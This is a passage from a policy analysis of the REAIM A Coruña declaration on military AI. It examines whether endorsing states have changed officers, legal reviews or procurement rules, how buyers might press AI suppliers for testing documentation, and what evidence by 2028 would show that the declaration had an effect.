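Unlike these four agreements, the Safe Schools Declaration, which Norway and Argentina led in 2015, has both of REAIM's handicaps. It has no legal force, and the United States, China and Russia have not endorsed it. Its endorsers, now more than 100, promise to follow guidelines against using schools and universities for military purposes. New Zealand put such limits into its military manual. The coalition that promotes the declaration has reported a fall in the military use of schools among early endorsers, though it has an interest in the result and the course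 of each war also affects the numbers. In 2021 the United States, China and Russia all voted for a UN Security Council resolution on protecting education in armed conflict, which passed unanimously.

This is somewhat encouraging for REAIM, but the promise about schools is simple, and a journalist or aid worker can see soldiers in a classroom. Most of what Pathways to Action recommends happens inside ministries and software, where outsiders would find it harder to check.

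### What the endorsers have done

Ten months after the summit, no endorser seems to have publicly attributed a new officer, policy or purchasing rule to the A Coruña declaration. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a SIPRI report published the month of the summit, found it "difficult to establish" how governments carry out even their older commitments when they buy military AI.

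The best evidence that voluntary declarations have an effect comes from the UNIDIR consultations, where officials said the first two REAIM texts had informed national policies and legal reviews. One state had set up a unit in its armed forces to check that their AI complies with the law of armed conflict, and others had named a national focal point for training programmes. But Afina mostly doesn't name the states, so outsiders can't check when or why they acted. Officials may also have given favourable answers out of politeness, since REAIM's organisers had invited them and were asking whether REAIM had worked.

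Afina names eight countries whose national AI strategies came up at the consultations: Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Vietnam. Some of the strategies are general and only partly relevant to the armed forces. Only Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines are on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of endorsers, so governments evidently write AI strategies whether or not they endorse REAIM's documents.

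A few endorsers have published enough for a comparison of dates.

| Endorser | Measure | Date | Link to REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Principles for military AI | 2019 | None; REAIM did not exist |
| United Kingdom | Ethical principles for defence AI | 2022 | None; REAIM did not exist |
| United Kingdom | A responsible AI officer in each defence organisation | By September 2024 | None stated |
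| Ukraine | Legal and ethical review of products on a state-run marketplace | Reported in 2025 | None stated; NATO standards and the law of armed conflict |
| Japan | Guideline for developing defence equipment with AI | June 2025 | Possible influence from the first two texts |

The United Kingdom is the best-documented case. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) show that 18 Responsible AI Senior Officers were in post 16 months before paragraph 21 of the declaration recommended something similar. The ministry's 2025 report on these officers traces their role to British policies of 2022 and 2024 and does not mention REAIM.

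When British officials give an international reason for their military AI policy, they tend to cite NATO. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the British directive on dependable AI, calls it vital that NATO allies share a common approach. The Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) record advice that an updated policy document might stress how well it fits NATO's principles. The United Kingdom would almost certainly have appointed its officers without REAIM.

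The influence may have run the other way, with REAIM's drafters adopting a role that already existed in the United Kingdom and the United States. Paragraph 21 could still be useful. The Montreux Document also collected practices that some governments already followed and recommended them to the rest. But in that case, any effect should show up in countries such as Panama or Senegal, which started with less, and not in the United Kingdom.

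The British officers' role is narrower than their title suggests. They do not test or certify AI systems, and the ministry calls their role "strategic and facilitative". They must submit yearly statements backed by evidence that auditors can check, which is more demanding than anything in paragraph 21. But the ministry describes its progress as at a "formative stage" and says its organisations need more consistent contract terms and more qualified staff.

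REAIM's influence on wording is also hard to trace. Goussac and Boulanin's comparison of nine sets of principles lists lawfulness in none of the four from 2019 to 2022 and in all five from 2023 to 2025. The first REAIM summit took place in early 2023, but the alliance had already listed lawfulness in 2021, and the comparison includes only the 2024 revision of NATO's strategy. The American political declaration of 2023 is another possible influence. Its first measure, as reproduced by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force Reserve unit, is that armed forces should adopt and implement its principles. If a country that endorsed both this declaration and a REAIM text starts legal reviews, the reason could be either text or something else.

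### Whether buyers can move suppliers

Just Security argues that a "global norm cascade" (when so many states follow a rule that the rest join in) is harder to achieve because much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. American companies answer first to the Pentagon, which wants contracts that allow any lawful use. Chinese companies depend even more on their government. States that endorse the declaration but buy AI from either country get products designed largely for other customers.

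Endorsers can still influence military practice as customers. The United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the declaration, and all buy a lot of military equipment. Most of the states UNIDIR consulted expect to buy AI from abroad rather than develop it, so they have the most control over it when they purchase it. In *Defence*, a written answer to the British parliament, Luke Pollard (2025) said that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as AI that the ministry builds itself. A company that wants British contracts has to take those standards seriously, wherever it is based.

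Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of a new British handbook, describes what suppliers should expect to provide. A "model card" records what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. A "system card" covers the whole product and the setting in which people will use it. A company can write most of this once and give it to every customer, so one demanding buyer can improve the documentation others receive.

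Changes to the product itself cost more, so companies are more likely to make them when buyers ask for the same thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can earn a profit of 5 million euros from each of four medium-sized armies, before the cost of an audit system that would take 8 million to build. If only one army insists on the system, the company gives up that contract. If all four want the same system, it spends 8 million to earn 20 million. If each wants a different one, the four systems would cost 32 million, so the company builds none. The first two REAIM texts did little to help buyers ask for the same thing. Pathways to Action could do more, but its paragraphs on testing and audit trails are still too general to put into a contract.

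Goussac and Boulanin recommend that governments fill this gap by publishing what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and test procedures. They also think governments must be able to check suppliers' claims independently, which few of the smaller endorsers could do alone. The United Kingdom has a shared testing platform, the AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026 and compares models against the defence ministry's benchmarks, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. If endorsers shared their test results, a country like Ghana would not need its own laboratory.

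A ministry has most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, which settles what the supplier must deliver and prove. But many companies now sell AI as a service and keep updating it over the internet long after signing. Buyers also have little influence over parts. Ukraine makes most of its own drones but still relies mainly on foreign components, whose makers may never sign a Ukrainian defence contract.

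Buyers may also value speed more than safeguards. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a British fast-track procurement route that opened in April 2026 aims to buy AI and other software in three months, down from an average of six and a half years. A March directive tells departments to prioritise British suppliers for national security reasons, which would reduce dependence on American companies. Three months may be enough for a product that arrives with good test records. Without those records, officials will have to choose between the deadline and their own directive on dependable AI.

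UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for suppliers in A Coruña. Companies can help develop it without endorsing it or accepting any binding commitment. Security companies had equally little obligation to follow the code that grew out of the Montreux Document until customers put it into contracts, and AI suppliers will probably have little obligation to follow the framework until their customers do the same.

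The objection about suppliers is therefore strongest for the most advanced general-purpose models, which a few large companies control and smaller armies can hardly influence. It is weaker for equipment that companies adapt to each customer, such as drones and targeting software. Endorsers can demand documents from almost any supplier, but changing how an American or Chinese model works will be much harder.

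### What would count as evidence by 2028

By the end of 2028, almost three years after REAIM's A Coruña declaration, ministries will have had time to change their rules and sign contracts under them. The declaration's paragraphs suggest what to look for.

| Paragraph | Would suggest an effect | Would mean little |
|---|---|---|
| 15, testing | A new standard contract that makes payment depend on tests for defined uses | A strategy that praises testing |
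| 16, legal reviews | A first review procedure in a country that had none | A statement that international law applies |
| 18, audit trails | A published inquiry that used them to explain an incident | A promise to keep records |
| 21, focal point | A named officer with staff and the power to delay a purchase | A new title for an existing official |
| 23, sharing policies | First publication of a country's review methods | Another seminar |
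| 26, national industry | Companies offer several endorsers the same test documents | A ministry sends companies a copy of the text |

The best single piece of evidence that the declaration changed military practice would be an internal rule citing it, adopted by a country that had no such rule before. Most governments won't provide this evidence, so researchers will have to compare endorsers with similar countries that stayed out.

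Researchers should compare changes rather than totals, because states that already had an AI policy found the earlier REAIM texts easier to endorse. Suppose that 9 of the 45 endorsers had a suitable officer at the start of 2026 and 27 have one in 2028, a rise from 20 to 60 per cent. If the number in 45 similar non-endorsing countries rose from 3 to 18, or from 7 to 40 per cent, most of the endorsers' increase would have happened anyway. The declaration could plausibly account for about 7 of the 40 percentage points.

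Comparing similar countries that made different choices could help show whether the declaration changes practice. Finland and Denmark endorsed it while Estonia and Latvia did not, and all four belong to NATO. Australia and the Philippines also endorsed it, but New Zealand and Malaysia did not. If Estonia and Latvia adopt the same purchasing rules as Finland and Denmark at about the same time, NATO is the more likely cause. If the Philippines starts legal reviews of targeting software and Malaysia doesn't, REAIM is a more likely cause, though the Philippines' close defence ties with the United States could also explain the difference.

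If the only endorsers that can show military AI policies in 2028 are those that already had them in 2026, that would be evidence that the declaration had no effect. The case for the declaration would be weaker still if those countries had also begun to waive their own tests to meet deadlines. Secrecy makes a complete assessment unlikely, but endorsers could allow a partial one by publishing their purchasing rules for military AI.
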